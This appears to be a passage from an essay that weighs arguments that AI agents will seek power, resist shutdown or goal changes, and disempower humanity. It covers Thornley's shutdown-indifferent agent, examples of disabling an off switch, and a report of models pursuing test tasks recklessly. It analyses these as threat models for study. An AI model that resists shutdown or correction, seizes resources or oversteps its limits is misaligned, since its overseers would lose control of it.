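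This objection also applies to Turner and Tadepalli's results, because they depend on counting outcomes. If the three outcomes on the right were nearly identical to the agent, a maximizer would go right only about half the time. Replacing the maximizer with a satisficer or a random chooser wouldn't reveal the problem, because it comes from how the modeller divides the world into outcomes.

The third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it actually has. An agent that values shutdown most won't resist it just because most rearrangements of its utilities would favour staying on. Those rearrangements would matter if training could easily have produced any of them instead, but counting them provides no evidence that it could.

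Tarsney was responding partly to Gallow and partly to an earlier version of these arguments in Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney defends the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. He adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be more than enough to worry people. This is a fair reason for caution, though the figure is hypothetical.

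Tarsney also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. Suppose several friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings any of the others suggested. Each then has complete power over the pizza without needing to disempower the others. People and AIs that want different things and won't defer to each other are more likely to compete for power. Predicting that an AI will disempower humanity therefore requires assumptions about people's goals and behaviour as well as the AI's.

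### An agent with no preference about when it stops

The agents with utility functions discussed so far have complete preferences, because a utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The report-writing AI described earlier, by contrast, has no preference about when it shuts down. Call everything that happens from when an agent starts until it stops for good a trajectory. The AI follows Thornley's proposal to train agents that have preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

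Suppose this AI can keep working or spend some time disabling its off switch:

| | Stops tonight | Stops next week |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 50% chance, 3 reports | 50% chance, 10 reports |
| Disable the switch | 5% chance, 2 reports | 95% chance, 9 reports |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of reports disables the switch, because disabling it yields 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.65 expected reports, while working yields 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each possible stopping time. Working gives it 3 reports instead of 2 if it stops tonight, and 10 instead of 9 if it stops next week, so it keeps working.

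Thornley proves that, given some other conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each possible shutdown time is. It acts as though it were certain that it couldn't affect when people shut it down. It doesn't need good goals to behave this way, and an agent that wanted only paperclips would do the same. However, the argument requires that resisting shutdown leave the agent with less of what it wants. If disabling the switch took no time away from the reports, the agent would have no preference either way and might disable it by chance.

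Thornley suggests training such agents by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and hiding their earlier choices from them, so that they learn to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked well for some simple agents, but it is much less clear that it would work for a system that can write software or run a company.

Whether or not rationality requires complete preferences, this agent shows that the prediction of resistance to shutdown can fail when complete preferences are replaced with Thornley's kind. The agent still optimizes well and keeps the same goals. It may also still acquire money or computing power, since these could help it write more reports before it stops, whenever that is, so the prediction about resources largely survives.

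### What a utility function can be about

Even if the pressure to avoid exploitation did turn useful AIs into expected-utility maximizers, the prediction that they would try to gain as many resources as they can would still depend on the premise that they care about the state of the world at large and care little about how they bring it about.

A utility function can cover an agent's actions as well as their results, as Shah's twitching robot illustrates. A more useful example is an AI that trades shares. It could get a utility of 1 for doing what a pure profit-seeker would do if that is legal, 1 for making no trade if it isn't, and 0 for anything else. This AI can have coherent preferences and trade as well as the law allows, but it has no reason to break the law to make more money.

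An AI's goals can also be narrow. A chess program that considers only legal moves can play far better than any human without trying to hack into the computer that runs its opponent, even though hacking might win it more games.

AIs may well end up with less well-behaved goals, because developers often find it easier to judge results than conduct. A trading firm knows its profits every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Companies might also feel pressure to use AIs with fewer scruples if their competitors did. Developers could train a profit-seeking AI first, then train a second one to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. That would cost more, and it wouldn't help if the first AI was too dangerous to train. The axioms of expected utility theory don't settle any of these claims about training and competition.

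Tarsney considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so it may still be more likely than not to seek power. But developers know something about the goals they are training for. If they instil an aversion worth 0.3 in the branch example, it has the same effect as any other 0.3 reduction in the utility of going right, and the maximizer goes right 45% of the time.

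Thorstad thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to give an AI such scruples. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that it can recognize the problem, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do during a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) judged that the company's AI models had pursued test tasks recklessly. That is a better fit for the prediction that an agent will neglect whatever its objective leaves out than for the prediction that it will seek power for almost any goal.

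The main predictions rest on different assumptions:

| Prediction: the AI will… | Coherent preferences | Optimization | Fixed goals | Further premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its options open | Full coherence not needed | Must be able to foresee and reach outcomes, but needn't pick the best | Until it uses the options, or expects to | Its likely goals don't favour the few outcomes that close off the rest |
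| Resist shutdown | Needs a preference about when it stops | Must see that resisting could work | Until it has acted | It gains more from staying on than resistance costs |
| Gather resources without limit | Must consistently favour having more | Must either never have enough or keep going for tiny gains | Until it spends the resources, or expects to | No rule or aversion outweighs the gains |
| Resist a change to its goals | Must prefer futures that serve its present goals | Must be able to compare a few plans | Until it has acted | It judges the future by its present goals |
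| Push a flawed objective to extremes | Must rank options consistently by the objective | Must get close to the best of a great many options | Long enough to find and take an extreme option | The objective omits something important, and harmful extremes exist |
| Disempower humanity | Must consistently favour control over what it would give up | Must outmatch people who try to stop it | Until the plan succeeds | Its power comes at people's expense, and it cares too little about that |
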